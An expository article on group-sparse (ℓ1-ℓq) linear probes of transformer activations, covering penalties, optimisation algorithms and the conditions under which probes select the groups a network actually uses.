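# Group-sparse probes of neural activations: can they recover the groups a network uses?

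## Probes, activations and three meanings of a relevant group

A group-sparse probe is a linear predictor that uses only a few groups of a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way from its input to its output. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, fit probes to find where a network holds information, such as whether a text is in French. A group-sparse probe also returns a short list of the groups it uses, for instance six attention heads out of a thousand. These may not be the groups the network itself uses.

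That reading is correct only if the probe finds the groups that a perfect linear predictor would use, and those groups are the ones the network itself relies on. Statisticians have studied the first condition closely since the 2000s, for regression problems in general, but their theorems do not cover the second.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For each token it holds a long vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

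The network alternates between two kinds of layer. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, a head first computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ for each token. It then forms a weighted sum $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ at token $i$, where the weights $A_{ij}$ come from comparing a "query" vector at $i$ with a "key" vector at $j$. Finally, it adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream. The vector $r_i$ is short, often with 64 or 128 entries.

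The other kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, handles each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and maps the results back into the stream. The numbers just after the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, count about 12,000 neurons in a model with 70 million parameters and about 524,000 in one with 6.9 billion. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" more broadly to mean any single dimension of any component, so one attention head in the BERT base model has 64 neurons. Using the word only for MLP units is less confusing when attention heads are also discussed.

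Only some sets of coordinates make sensible groups. If we rotated the residual stream, and rotated every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. An individual coordinate of the residual stream therefore has no special meaning, and neither does a block such as coordinates 1 to 128. In contrast, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that a single neuron means something by itself. The architecture fixes the boundaries between heads, so all the numbers in one head's output form a natural group.

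### Linear probes

Fitting a linear probe requires labelled examples and a network whose weights stay fixed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a typical procedure in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They assembled 113 datasets of prompts with yes-or-no labels, ran a language model on each prompt, and recorded the vector of activations at the last token. Then they trained a logistic regression to predict the label from that vector. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations over all its tokens instead. This average cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns.

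However the probe is trained, it computes a score $b + x^\top\beta$, where $x$ holds the activations for one example, $\beta$ holds one coefficient per activation, and $b$ is a constant. If most coefficients are zero, the nonzero ones point to particular places in the network. For example, *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) uses one number per attention head to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Its probe is trained with a lasso penalty, which grows with the absolute value of every coefficient and leaves only a sparse subset of heads with nonzero coefficients.

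The lasso is enough there because each head contributes a single number. A head's full output has 128 numbers, and a lasso probe might keep three of them from one head, eleven from the next and one from each of forty others, which would not really select heads. A group penalty selects whole heads because it either sets all 128 of a head's coefficients to zero or keeps the head in.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

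Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Many neurons respond to several unrelated features rather than to a single one. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions.

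The idea rests on features being directions in the space of activations, which add up when several features are present. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an image model, where the activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball come close to the activations for a picture containing both. A space of $k$ dimensions has room for only $k$ directions at right angles to each other, so further features have to overlap with existing ones. Reading off one feature then also picks up some of the signal from features it overlaps with. This interference seldom does harm when features are rare, because two overlapping features are then seldom present together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data. When features were almost always present,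 a network represented only the most important ones, at right angles. As features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Superposition can make a linear probe fit a feature poorly even when the network can recover that feature almost perfectly. For example, two rare, non-negative features $f_1$ and $f_2$ with equal variance might be stored in one activation as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A later layer can recover $f_1$ almost perfectly by keeping $h$ when it is positive and replacing it with zero otherwise. The best linear predictor of $f_1$ from $h$ explains only half the variance, however much data is used to fit it.

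Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition. An SAE is a small, separate network trained on a model's activations. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer vector that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the original from the few nonzero entries. Each entry of the long vector is an SAE latent, and each latent has its own direction in the decoder's dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues worked with SAEs of roughly 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. One latent appeared to respond to mentions of living rooms. A probe can take latents as inputs, just as it can take neurons or head outputs. It is uncertain whether latents match the concepts the model works with, since, as Kantamneni and colleagues stress, nobody has a ground truth for those concepts.

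### Notation

The symbols below follow Liu and Zhang's *On the ℓ1-ℓq Regularized Regression* (2008), though some papers swap $p$ and $m$. The last column gives values for a small invented example of predicting whether a text is French or English from the outputs of one layer's 32 attention heads, each averaged over the text.

| Symbol | Meaning | French example |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | number of examples | 2,000 texts |
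| $p$ | number of groups | 32 heads |
| $d_j$ | number of coordinates in group $j$ | 128 for every head |
| $m = \sum_j d_j$ | number of columns in all | 4,096 |
| $X$ | design matrix, $n \times m$; the block $X_j$ holds the columns of group $j$ | averaged head outputs |
| $Y$ | labels, one per example | 1 for French, 0 for English |
| $\beta$ | coefficients; $\beta_j$ is the part for group $j$ | 128 numbers per head |
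| $s$ | number of relevant groups | unknown |

Liu and Zhang centre the columns and the labels at zero, which removes the constant $b$. A hat marks an estimate from data ($\hat\beta$), and a star marks its target ($\beta^*$). Even this small case has twice as many columns as texts, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

### Selected, predictive and used

"Relevant group" can mean three things. The selected groups are those with nonzero coefficients in the probe that someone actually fitted:

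$$\hat S = \{\, j : \hat\beta_j \neq 0 \,\}.$$

They depend on the sample, on the penalty and on how strongly it applies.

The population support is the set of groups that the best linear predictor would use given unlimited data. Bach (2007), in *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning*, defines it without supposing that the label really is a linear function of the inputs. Let $\beta^*$ and $b^*$ minimise the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}(Y - x^\top\beta - b)^2$ over the whole distribution of examples. Then

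$$S = \{\, j : \beta^*_j \neq 0 \,\}, \qquad s = |S|.$$

If no activation is an exact linear combination of the others, $\beta^*$ is unique and $S$ is well defined. However, $S$ depends on the distribution of texts and the choice of inputs. Replacing English texts with Spanish ones may change $S$ even if the network stays the same.

The causally used groups, $C$, are those for which altering the group changes the network's own output in the behaviour under study. The usual alteration is ablation, which replaces a group's activations with zero or another fixed value. For example, *Focusing on Language* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a head's importance for a language as the average rise in the model's prediction error on text in that language when the head's output is set to zero. Ablating almost any head changes the output a little, so in practice $C$ also depends on a threshold.

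Selection theory concerns the first two sets. Its central property, selection consistency, is that $\mathbb{P}(\hat S = S) \to 1$ as the data grow. The theory cannot cover $C$, because $C$ depends on what later layers do with the activations, and the design matrix does not contain that information.

The French example shows how far apart the sets can be. To keep the algebra short, let each head give one number instead of 128, and let $z$ be a signal that runs higher in French text than in English. Suppose that:

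- Head 17 outputs $z$, but no later layer depends on it.
- Head 4 outputs $z + v$, where $v$ is a fluctuation unrelated to $z$ or to the language. Later layers use head 4 to favour French words.
- Head 9 does some job that every language needs. Its average output is the same in French and English, and zeroing it damages the model's predictions in both.
- The other 29 heads have nothing to do with the matter.

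A linear predictor with coefficients $a$ on head 17 and $c$ on head 4 computes $az + c(z+v) = (a+c)z + cv$. Since $v$ carries no information about the label, any nonzero $c$ only adds error, and the best predictor sets $c = 0$. The population support is therefore $\{17\}$, which is disjoint from $\{4, 9\}$, the set causally used to predict the next word in French text. With enough data, a probe that met every condition of the theory would select head 17, the one informative head that the network does not use.

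With limited data, the probe may select yet another set. If $v$ has a quarter of the variance of $z$, heads 4 and 17 have a correlation of about 0.89, and a modest sample may be too small to distinguish them. The probe might return $\{4, 17\}$, or $\{17, 23\}$ if head 23 happens to correlate with the labels in the sampled texts. Keeping head 4 would be a mistake by the standard of selection theory, even though it would be the only causally correct head in the selected set.

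The population support $S$ can also include a head that is uncorrelated with the language of the text. If we remove head 17 and let head 11 output only $v$, head 11 has no such correlation. But subtracting it from head 4 removes $v$ and leaves exactly $z$, so the best predictor uses both heads and head 11 belongs to $S$.

Although the example is contrived, published work describes its elements. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the sparsest classifier may miss important neurons that are redundant in the dataset, as happens to head 4. Liu, Song and colleagues found heads like head 9 that matter in every language they tested, and others that matter mostly in one. Sajjad and colleagues class probing and ablation as separate families of methods, and only ablation is connected to the model's predictions. Shi and colleagues draw the same distinction in their scale for grading evidence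 about features, where a successful probe supports a claim near the bottom and a claim near the top needs an intervention.

### Four assumptions behind the guarantees

Even the first step, from $\hat S$ to $S$, has conditions. Liu and Zhang's result on selection starts from the model

$$Y = X\beta^* + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2) \ \text{independently}.$$

This model assumes that the label is a weighted sum of activations plus Gaussian noise, which has the same variance for every example and is independent across examples. If the model holds, the true set of relevant groups is the same as the population support. A label that can only be 0 or 1 cannot have Gaussian noise, because the error can take only two values for any given activations. Bach's analysis assumes neither linearity nor Gaussian noise of constant variance, but its result is about recovering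 the support of the best linear predictor rather than the true set of relevant groups. It still requires independent examples and a number of groups that stays fixed as the data grow.

The third assumption is that the true support is sparse, $s \ll p$. Liu and Zhang let the number of groups far exceed the number of examples, which can work only if few of the groups matter. Superposition gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because a feature whose direction spans hundreds of neurons has no small set of neurons to recover. The same feature might still lie within a few heads or SAE latents, so whether the assumption holds can depend on how a researcher defines the groups.

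The fourth condition is limited correlation. The relevant groups must not predict an irrelevant group too well, or the penalty may select the irrelevant one however many examples there are. This condition looks hard to meet for attention heads. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports regressions that predict one head's activations from those of a few others, in models including Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B. With three other heads as inputs, the regressions explained on average 71% of the variance in a head's key vectors.

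## How the ℓ1-ℓq penalty keeps or drops a group

Selection theory studies the coefficients that solve one optimisation problem. In the form that Liu and Zhang give it, the problem is

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \; \frac{1}{2n}\|Y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} d_j^{1/q'} \|\beta_j\|_q , \qquad \frac1q + \frac1{q'} = 1 .$$

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is the ℓ1-ℓq penalty, with strength $\lambda$. The ℓq norm of a group's coefficients, $\|\beta_j\|_q$, is the sum of their absolute values for $q = 1$, their Euclidean length for $q = 2$, and their largest absolute value for $q = \infty$. The matching values of $q'$ are $\infty$, 2 and 1. Liu and Zhang scale every column of $X$ to variance one, so that coordinates with large activations do not get a smaller penalty for the same effect on the prediction.

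The factor $d_j^{1/q'}$ adjusts for the size of the group. For a head with 128 coordinates, it equals 1 for $q = 1$, 11.3 for $q = 2$ and 128 for $q = \infty$. If all 128 coefficients have the same absolute value $a$, the penalty on the head is $128\lambda a$ for every $q$. If only one coefficient is nonzero, with absolute value $a$, the penalty is $\lambda a$ for $q = 1$, $11.3\lambda a$ for $q = 2$ and $128\lambda a$ for $q = \infty$. A larger $q$ therefore increases the penalty for using only part of a group, relative to using all of it. With $q = 1$ there is no group effect, and the method is the ordinary lasso.

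### The rule for dropping a group

To see why whole groups end up at exactly zero, hold the coefficients of all the other groups fixed. Let $r$ be the part of $Y$ that they leave unexplained, and let $c_j = X_j^\top r / n$. The vector $c_j$ has one entry per coordinate of group $j$, which measures how strongly that coordinate correlates with the residual $r$. (Strictly these are covariances, since nobody rescales the residual.)

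Now move $\beta_j$ away from zero by a step of size $t$ in some direction $u$ with $\|u\|_q = 1$. The objective changes by

$$-\,t\, c_j^\top u \;+\; \frac{t^2}{2n}\|X_j u\|_2^2 \;+\; t\,\lambda d_j^{1/q'} .$$

The middle term is negligible for small $t$, so the step helps only if $c_j^\top u$ is greater than $\lambda d_j^{1/q'}$. The largest value $c_j^\top u$ can take over all such directions is, by definition, the dual norm of $c_j$, and the dual of the ℓq norm is the ℓq′ norm. Hence group $j$ stays at zero exactly when

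$$\|c_j\|_{q'} \le \lambda d_j^{1/q'} .$$

A ridge penalty, which adds up squared coefficients, would not drop a group that has any correlation with the residual. The penalty grows with $t^2$, so a small enough step away from zero always reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

The rule is half of the optimality conditions that Liu and Zhang state for the whole problem. The other half is that the dual norm equals $\lambda d_j^{1/q'}$ for each selected group, where $c_j$ now uses the residual of the complete fit. All selected groups are therefore tied on this measure, so it cannot rank them by importance.

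Dividing both sides of the rule by $d_j^{1/q'}$ turns the dual norm into a kind of average, which makes the three cases easier to compare.

| $q$ | Name | A group stays out while $\lambda$ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lasso | the largest absolute correlation among its coordinates |
| 2 | group lasso | the root mean square of its correlations |
| $\infty$ | iCAP | the mean absolute correlation |

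Without the size weights, the penalty would favor large groups. If a head has nothing to do with the label, each of its 128 correlations in a sample of 2,000 texts would still typically be about $1/\sqrt{2000} \approx 0.022$ away from zero, and their Euclidean norm would be about 0.25. An unweighted penalty would therefore treat the head like a single neuron that has a correlation of 0.25 with the label. With the weights, the penalty depends on the root mean square of the correlations instead, which stays near 0.022 however large the head is.

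### Shrinkage, and an example where q reverses the order

For $q = 2$ the coefficients have a simple formula if the columns within each group are orthonormal, meaning uncorrelated with each other and of variance one. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, derived it for the original group lasso. In the scaling used here it reads

$$\hat\beta_j = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda\sqrt{d_j}}{\|c_j\|_2}\right)_{+} c_j ,$$

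where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Without a penalty the solution would be $c_j$ itself. The penalty multiplies the entire vector by one factor between 0 and 1, so it changes the length of the coefficient vector and keeps its direction. When all columns in all groups are orthonormal, $c_j$ is simply $X_j^\top Y/n$, and each group's fate is independent of the others.

Suppose there are two such groups with two coordinates each, and the label has variance one. Group A's correlations with the label are (0.3, 0.3) and group B's are (0.5, 0). As $\lambda$ falls from a high value, the groups enter the fit at these points:

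| | $q = 1$ | $q = 2$ | $q = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A enters at $\lambda =$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B enters at $\lambda =$ | 0.50 | 0.354 | 0.25 |
| A's coefficients at $\lambda = 0.2$ | (0.10, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.10) |
| B's coefficients at $\lambda = 0.2$ | (0.30, 0) | (0.22, 0) | (0.10, 0) |

B enters first under $q = 1$ and $q = 2$, but A enters first under $q = \infty$. If a researcher stopped at the first group, the choice of $q$ alone would determine which one the probe selects. B is the better predictor, explaining 25% of the label's variance compared with 18% for A. For groups of equal size in an orthonormal design, $q = 2$ always adds groups in order of the variance they explain, because group $j$ explains $\|c_j\|_2^2$ of the variance. The order can differ under $q = 1$ and $q = \infty$.

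The effect gets stronger in larger groups. For example, one attention head might have a single coordinate out of 128 with a correlation of 0.5 with the label and no correlation in the rest, while another has a correlation of 0.05 in all 128. Ignoring sampling noise, the first head enters at 0.5 for $q = 1$, at 0.044 for $q = 2$ and at 0.004 for $q = \infty$. The second enters at 0.05 in every case. So even the group lasso ($q = 2$) picks the head with the diffuse signal first, while the lasso ($q = 1$) picks the other head long before it.

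When $q = \infty$, the solution for an orthonormal group cuts the largest entries of $c_j$ down to a common ceiling, set so that the total amount cut equals $\lambda d_j$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, correlations of (0.5, 0.3) become coefficients of (0.2, 0.2), whereas $q = 2$ gives (0.26, 0.15) and preserves their ratio. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011), a monograph on computing such estimates, describes this pull towards equal magnitudes as a possibly undesired effect.

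Liu and Zhang do not name a best $q$. They suggest that $q = \infty$ may suit relevant groups whose coefficients are all of similar size, and that $q = 1$ may be better when some are tiny compared with the others, but nobody knows the coefficients in advance. A separate reason to use $q = 2$ for activations is that rotating the coordinates inside a group leaves its penalty unchanged.

### Block coordinate descent

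In general the groups correlate with each other, so each group's $c_j$ depends on the coefficients of the rest, and no formula gives the whole solution at once. The standard algorithm, block coordinate descent, solves for one group at a time:

1. Choose $\lambda$. Every group is at zero when $\lambda$ is at least $\lambda_{\max} = \max_j \|X_j^\top Y/n\|_{q'} / d_j^{1/q'}$, so a search starts there and works downwards.
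2. Start with all coefficients at zero or, better, at the solution for the previous $\lambda$.
3. Take the first group. Subtract the predictions of all other groups from $Y$ and compute $c_j$ from what remains.
4. If $\|c_j\|_{q'} \le \lambda d_j^{1/q'}$, set $\beta_j$ to zero. Otherwise, minimise the objective over $\beta_j$ alone.
5. Go on to the next group. After the last one, begin again, and stop when a full pass barely changes the predictions.

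Algorithms of this kind can get stuck when the objective has kinks. With a penalty on $|\beta_1 - \beta_2|$, for example, moving either coefficient alone might increase the objective even though moving both together would decrease it. The ℓ1-ℓq penalty avoids this problem because it is a sum of separate terms, one for each group. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* explains that this separability is enough for convergence, though strong correlations between inputs slow it down.

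Step 4 takes the most work. The shrinkage formula needs orthonormal columns within the group, and the coordinates of a real attention head correlate with each other. If $\Sigma_j = X_j^\top X_j/n$ is their covariance matrix, the solution for $q = 2$ satisfies

$$\beta_j = \left(\Sigma_j + \frac{\lambda\sqrt{d_j}}{\|\beta_j\|_2}\, I\right)^{-1} c_j ,$$

which has the unknown length $\|\beta_j\|_2$ on both sides. Yang and Hastie (2024), in *A Fast and Scalable Pathwise-Solver for Group Lasso and Elastic Net*, first rotate the group's coordinates so that $\Sigma_j$ becomes diagonal. That leaves an equation in a single unknown number, the length, which they solve by Newton's method. *Exact block-wise optimization in group lasso and sparse group lasso* (2010) likewise reduces the exact update to one search along a line.

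A common shortcut is to replace each group's columns with orthonormal combinations of them, use the simple formula, and convert the coefficients back. Yang and Hastie point out that this solves a different problem, one that penalises $\|X_j\beta_j\|_2$, the size of the group's contribution to the prediction, instead of $\|\beta_j\|_2$.

The two versions can give very different results. Suppose a group has two coordinates that have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and correlations of 0.3 and 0 with the label. In the original problem, the group enters the model at $\lambda = 0.21$. After orthonormalisation it enters at 0.49, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes variation that is irrelevant to the label, and the pair explains 47% of the label's variance. "The group lasso" can refer to either version, and the two may select different heads when activations are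 correlated.

Solving for many values of $\lambda$ takes little more time than solving for one. Yang and Hastie typically use 100 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and start each fit from the previous solution. Their software also skips groups that are likely to stay at zero, which are those whose correlation with the previous residual is below the new threshold by more than the gap between the old $\lambda$ and the new one. This occasionally skips a group that should be kept, so the software then checks every skipped group against the dropping rule. On a dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 groups of three columns, fitting the group lasso and two related penalties at 100 values each took half a second on a laptop.

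The penalized loss is harder to minimize when groups are large. Yang and Hastie simulated data with 100 coordinates in each group, close to the size of an attention head, and every other package they tried ended far from the minimum. Software that stops early can return the wrong groups, regardless of the penalty's statistical properties. Checking the optimality conditions on the final coefficients takes little compute and would catch this error.

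### Labels that are 0 or 1

For logistic regression probes, Meier, van de Geer and Bühlmann (2008), in *The group lasso for logistic regression*, keep the $q = 2$ penalty and replace the squared error with the negative log-likelihood:

$$\min_{b,\,\beta}\; -\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[ y_i \eta_i - \log(1 + e^{\eta_i}) \Big] + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^p \sqrt{d_j}\,\|\beta_j\|_2 , \qquad \eta_i = b + x_i^\top \beta .$$

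The model's probability that $y_i = 1$ is $\pi_i = 1/(1 + e^{-\eta_i})$. Group $j$ now stays at zero when $\|X_j^\top (y - \pi)\|_2 \le \lambda\sqrt{d_j}$, with $\pi$ computed while the group's coefficients are zero. The rule is the same as before except that the residual is the label minus the fitted probability. (The loss here is a sum over examples and not an average, so $\lambda$ is larger by a factor of $n$.)

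The algorithm must now also update the constant $b$ in each pass, without a penalty, because centring the data no longer removes it. Even an orthonormal group has no closed-form update, so Meier and colleagues suggest either minimising over the group numerically or approximating the log-likelihood by a quadratic function whose curvature is the same in every direction, which lets the shrinkage formula apply. They prefer the second method for large problems. With the second method, a line search shortens the step if necessary so that the true objective falls.

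Yang and Hastie instead make the approximation in an outer loop. They replace the logistic loss with a weighted squared error around the current fit, solve the resulting group lasso problem in full, and repeat, usually one to five times. The weight of example $i$ is $\pi_i(1 - \pi_i)$, which is close to zero for texts that the probe already classifies with near certainty. To keep the calculation stable, they set a tiny positive minimum for the weights.

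The penalty can also give logistic regression a solution when it would otherwise have none. The French example from the previous section has 4,096 columns and 2,000 texts, so some linear score will almost surely separate French from English perfectly in the sample. Unpenalised logistic regression then has no solution, because scaling up that score's coefficients always improves the fit. Meier and colleagues prove that with $\lambda > 0$ a minimum exists as long as both labels occur in the data.

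None of this requires the log-odds of the label to be linear in the activations. For the logistic group lasso, *Non-asymptotic Oracle Inequalities for the Lasso and Group Lasso* (2012) assumes no true parameter and aims to come close to the best model in a given class. A researcher can therefore compute the estimator for any probe dataset that contains both labels, and the assumptions matter only for interpreting the selected groups.

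### One neuron, many labels

A group need not consist of several activations. Suppose a researcher has $K$ labels for each text, such as its language, its topic and whether it contains code, and wants one set of neurons that serves for all of them. Each neuron then has $K$ coefficients, one per label, and these form the group. With the coefficients in a matrix $B$ that has a row for each neuron and a column for each label, the problem is

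$$\min_B \; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^K \|Y_{\cdot k} - X B_{\cdot k}\|_2^2 + \lambda K^{1/q'} \sum_{i=1}^m \|B_{i\cdot}\|_q .$$

Statisticians call this multi-task or multi-response regression. The simultaneous lasso, an early method for it, is the $q = \infty$ case, as Liu and Zhang note. The problem needs no new algorithm, because stacking the $K$ label vectors into one long vector and giving each label its own copy of the design matrix turns it into the one at the start of this section. A neuron's $K$ columns then have their nonzero entries in different rows, so they are orthogonal to each other even if the neurons themselves are strongly correlated. The simple shrinkage formula therefore holds exactly for $q = 2$ with squared error.

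In the earlier example, A could be a neuron that has a correlation of 0.3 with both of two labels, and B a neuron that has a correlation of 0.5 with the first label and none with the second. The specialist B enters first under a lasso or group lasso penalty, while the generalist A enters first under $q = \infty$. With more labels, $q = 2$ also shifts towards generalists. Among twelve labels, a neuron with a correlation of 0.5 for one label and none for the others enters at 0.144, after a neuron with a correlation of 0.15 for all twelve.

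A multi-task probe can therefore miss a neuron that responds only to French, even though a separate probe for French would find it. Because $q = 2$ normally gives a selected neuron nonzero coefficients for every label, a researcher can't tell from the selection alone which label the neuron was useful for.

### At most n groups

Liu and Zhang prove that, for every $q$, some solution uses at most $n$ groups, however many there are. Each active group contributes a vector of predictions $X_j\hat\beta_j$ with $n$ entries, one per example. If more than $n$ groups are active, these vectors are linearly dependent, so $\sum_j a_j X_j\hat\beta_j = 0$ for some numbers $a_j$ that are not all zero. Multiplying each group's coefficients by $1 + t a_j$ then leaves the predictions unchanged.

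The penalty also stays the same. While every factor $1 + t a_j$ is positive, the penalty is a linear function of $t$. If its slope were not zero, a small step in one direction would lower the objective, which is impossible at a minimum. We can therefore move $t$ away from zero until one of the factors reaches zero and its group drops out, and repeat until at most $n$ groups remain. At each step, we must remove the group whose factor reaches zero first. Liu and Zhang's printed proof removes an arbitrary group, which can reverse the signs of another group's coefficients and so break the optimality conditions, but the result is correct.

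For 32 heads and 2,000 texts, the bound does not matter. For the 524,000 neurons of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with each neuron as its own group, it means that a lasso probe trained with squared error on 2,000 texts never needs more than 2,000 neurons, a limit set by the size of the dataset. A short list of selected neurons is therefore weak evidence that the network stores the property in few places, since the probe would also select 2,000 or fewer if the property were spread across 50,000 neurons.

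When there are more columns than examples, the minimum may not be unique. At least one solution satisfies the bound, but Liu and Zhang warn that others can have more than $n$ active groups. The simplest example of a non-unique minimum is two heads with identical outputs. Any division of the coefficients between them, including giving everything to one head, yields the same predictions and the same penalty, so which of the two appears in $\hat S$ depends only on the algorithm's starting point and the order in which it visits the groups.

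## Conditions for selecting exactly the right groups

Outputs that are correlated but not identical can also lead to wrong selections, even with unlimited data and hardly any noise. The penalty shrinks the coefficients of the relevant groups too much, which leaves part of their signal in the residual, and the fit may then include an irrelevant group that correlates with this leftover signal. Theorems about exact selection limit these correlations. They also require a penalty strong enough to keep out noise, and true coefficients large enough to remain nonzero under that penalty.

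### Liu and Zhang's theorem

Liu and Zhang state their theorem for every $q$ from 1 to $\infty$. It assumes the linear model with independent Gaussian noise and treats the activations as fixed numbers, so that only the noise is random. Let $X_S$ hold the columns of all $s$ relevant groups, and write $\Sigma_{SS} = X_S^\top X_S/n$ and $\Sigma_{jS} = X_j^\top X_S/n$ for the covariances. Let $\bar d$ be the size of the largest group, and let $\rho^* = \min_{j \in S}\|\beta^*_j\|_\infty$, which is the largest absolute coefficient in the weakest relevant group. Then $\mathbb{P}(\hat S = S) \to 1$ under four conditions:

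- Invertibility: the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{SS}$ stays above some constant $C_{\min} > 0$.
- Correlation: for some $\delta > 0$, every irrelevant group $j$ satisfies $\|\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\|_{q',q'} \le 1 - \delta$.
- Noise: $\lambda^2 n / \log((p-s)\bar d) \to \infty$.
- Signal: $\dfrac{1}{\rho^*}\left\{\sqrt{\dfrac{\log(s\bar d)}{n}} + \lambda\, \bar d^{\,1/q'}\,\|\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\|_{\infty,\infty}\right\} \to 0$.

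The matrix $\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ holds the least-squares coefficients for predicting group $j$ from the relevant groups. Its norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, with length measured by the ℓq′ norm. Statisticians call a limit of this kind an irrepresentable condition, because the relevant groups must not represent an irrelevant one too well. The norm in the signal condition is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$. (The theorem also assumes that $\bar d$ grows without bound, but more slowly than $n$.)

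The noise condition needs a large $\lambda$ and the signal condition a small one, but a wide range of values satisfies both. Liu and Zhang consider $q = \infty$ with groups of size $n^{1/5}$ and a $\rho^*$ that stays away from zero. The logarithm of the number of groups can then grow almost as fast as $n^{3/5}$. If $\rho^*$ shrinks as the data grow, it must shrink more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$.

Requiring $\Sigma_{SS}$ to be invertible is restrictive when groups are large. With 2,000 texts and 128 coordinates per head, it cannot be invertible if more than 15 heads are relevant, because those heads have more columns than there are texts. *Super-resolved Lasso* (2023) shows that invertibility is an unnecessarily strong condition when groups have more than one coordinate, and replaces it with a weaker one in a result for small noise. To see why a weaker condition might be enough, suppose that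 two different coefficient vectors both minimise the group lasso objective. Their average must also minimise it, which is possible only if each group's coefficients point in the same direction in both vectors. Ties can therefore arise only from linear dependence among the $s$ prediction vectors $X_j\hat\beta_j$, which can be linearly independent even when the individual columns are not.

### The witness proof

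Liu and Zhang adapt their proof from earlier work on the lasso. They construct a candidate solution, called a witness, that uses exactly the right groups, then check that it solves the full problem.

To build it, suppose that we know $S$. We fit the penalised regression to the relevant groups alone and set all other coefficients to zero. If $r$ is the residual, the optimality conditions give $X_k^\top r/n = \lambda d_k^{1/q'} g_k$ for each relevant group $k$, where $g_k$ has ℓq′ norm one if the group's coefficients are nonzero, and at most one otherwise. For $q = 2$, $g_k$ is simply the direction of the coefficients, $\hat\beta_k/\|\hat\beta_k\|_2$. Let $G$ be the vector that stacks all the $d_k^{1/q'} g_k$. Substituting $Y = X_S\beta^*_S + \varepsilon$ and solving for the coefficients gives

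$$\hat\beta_S = \beta^*_S + \Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\frac{X_S^\top\varepsilon}{n} - \lambda\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}G .$$

This step uses invertibility. The second term on the right is an error due to noise, and the third is the shrinkage.

The estimate must also keep every relevant group. Each contains a coefficient of absolute value at least $\rho^*$, so it is enough that no coefficient is wrong by more than $\rho^*/2$. The noise error in each coordinate is Gaussian with variance at most $\sigma^2/(nC_{\min})$, and the largest of these errors has expected size at most $3\sigma\sqrt{\log(s\bar d)/(nC_{\min})}$. The shrinkage is at most $\lambda \bar d^{\,1/q'}\|\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\|_{\infty,\infty}$. The signal condition makes both negligible compared with $\rho^*$.

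Finally, every irrelevant group has to obey the dropping rule, $\|c_j\|_{q'} \le \lambda d_j^{1/q'}$. Inserting the coefficients into $c_j = X_j^\top r/n$ gives

$$c_j = \lambda\,\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}G + \frac{1}{n}X_j^\top(I - P)\varepsilon ,$$

where $P$ projects onto the columns of $X_S$. Each coordinate of the noise term has a variance of at most $\sigma^2/n$, and there are at most $(p-s)\bar d$ such coordinates. The largest is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log((p-s)\bar d)/n}$, which the noise condition makes negligible next to $\lambda$.

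The assumption of Gaussian noise is needed only for these bounds on the largest error. Nardi and Rinaldo, in *On the Asymptotic Properties of The Group Lasso Estimator for Linear Models*, prove a similar theorem for $q = 2$ and point out that independent errors with sub-Gaussian tails, which all bounded errors have, would also suffice.

The other term in $c_j$ is the relevant groups' leftover signal as seen by group $j$. Dividing it by the threshold $\lambda d_j^{1/q'}$ gives what we can call the leakage into group $j$:

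$$L_j = d_j^{-1/q'}\,\big\|\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}G\big\|_{q'} .$$

The $\lambda$ cancels because a weaker penalty reduces the signal left in the residual and the threshold for a group to enter by the same factor, so neither a smaller $\lambda$ nor more data helps against leakage. If $L_j$ is below one for every irrelevant group, the witness solves the full problem. It is then the only solution, because all solutions have the same residual, and any group strictly below its threshold is zero in all of them.

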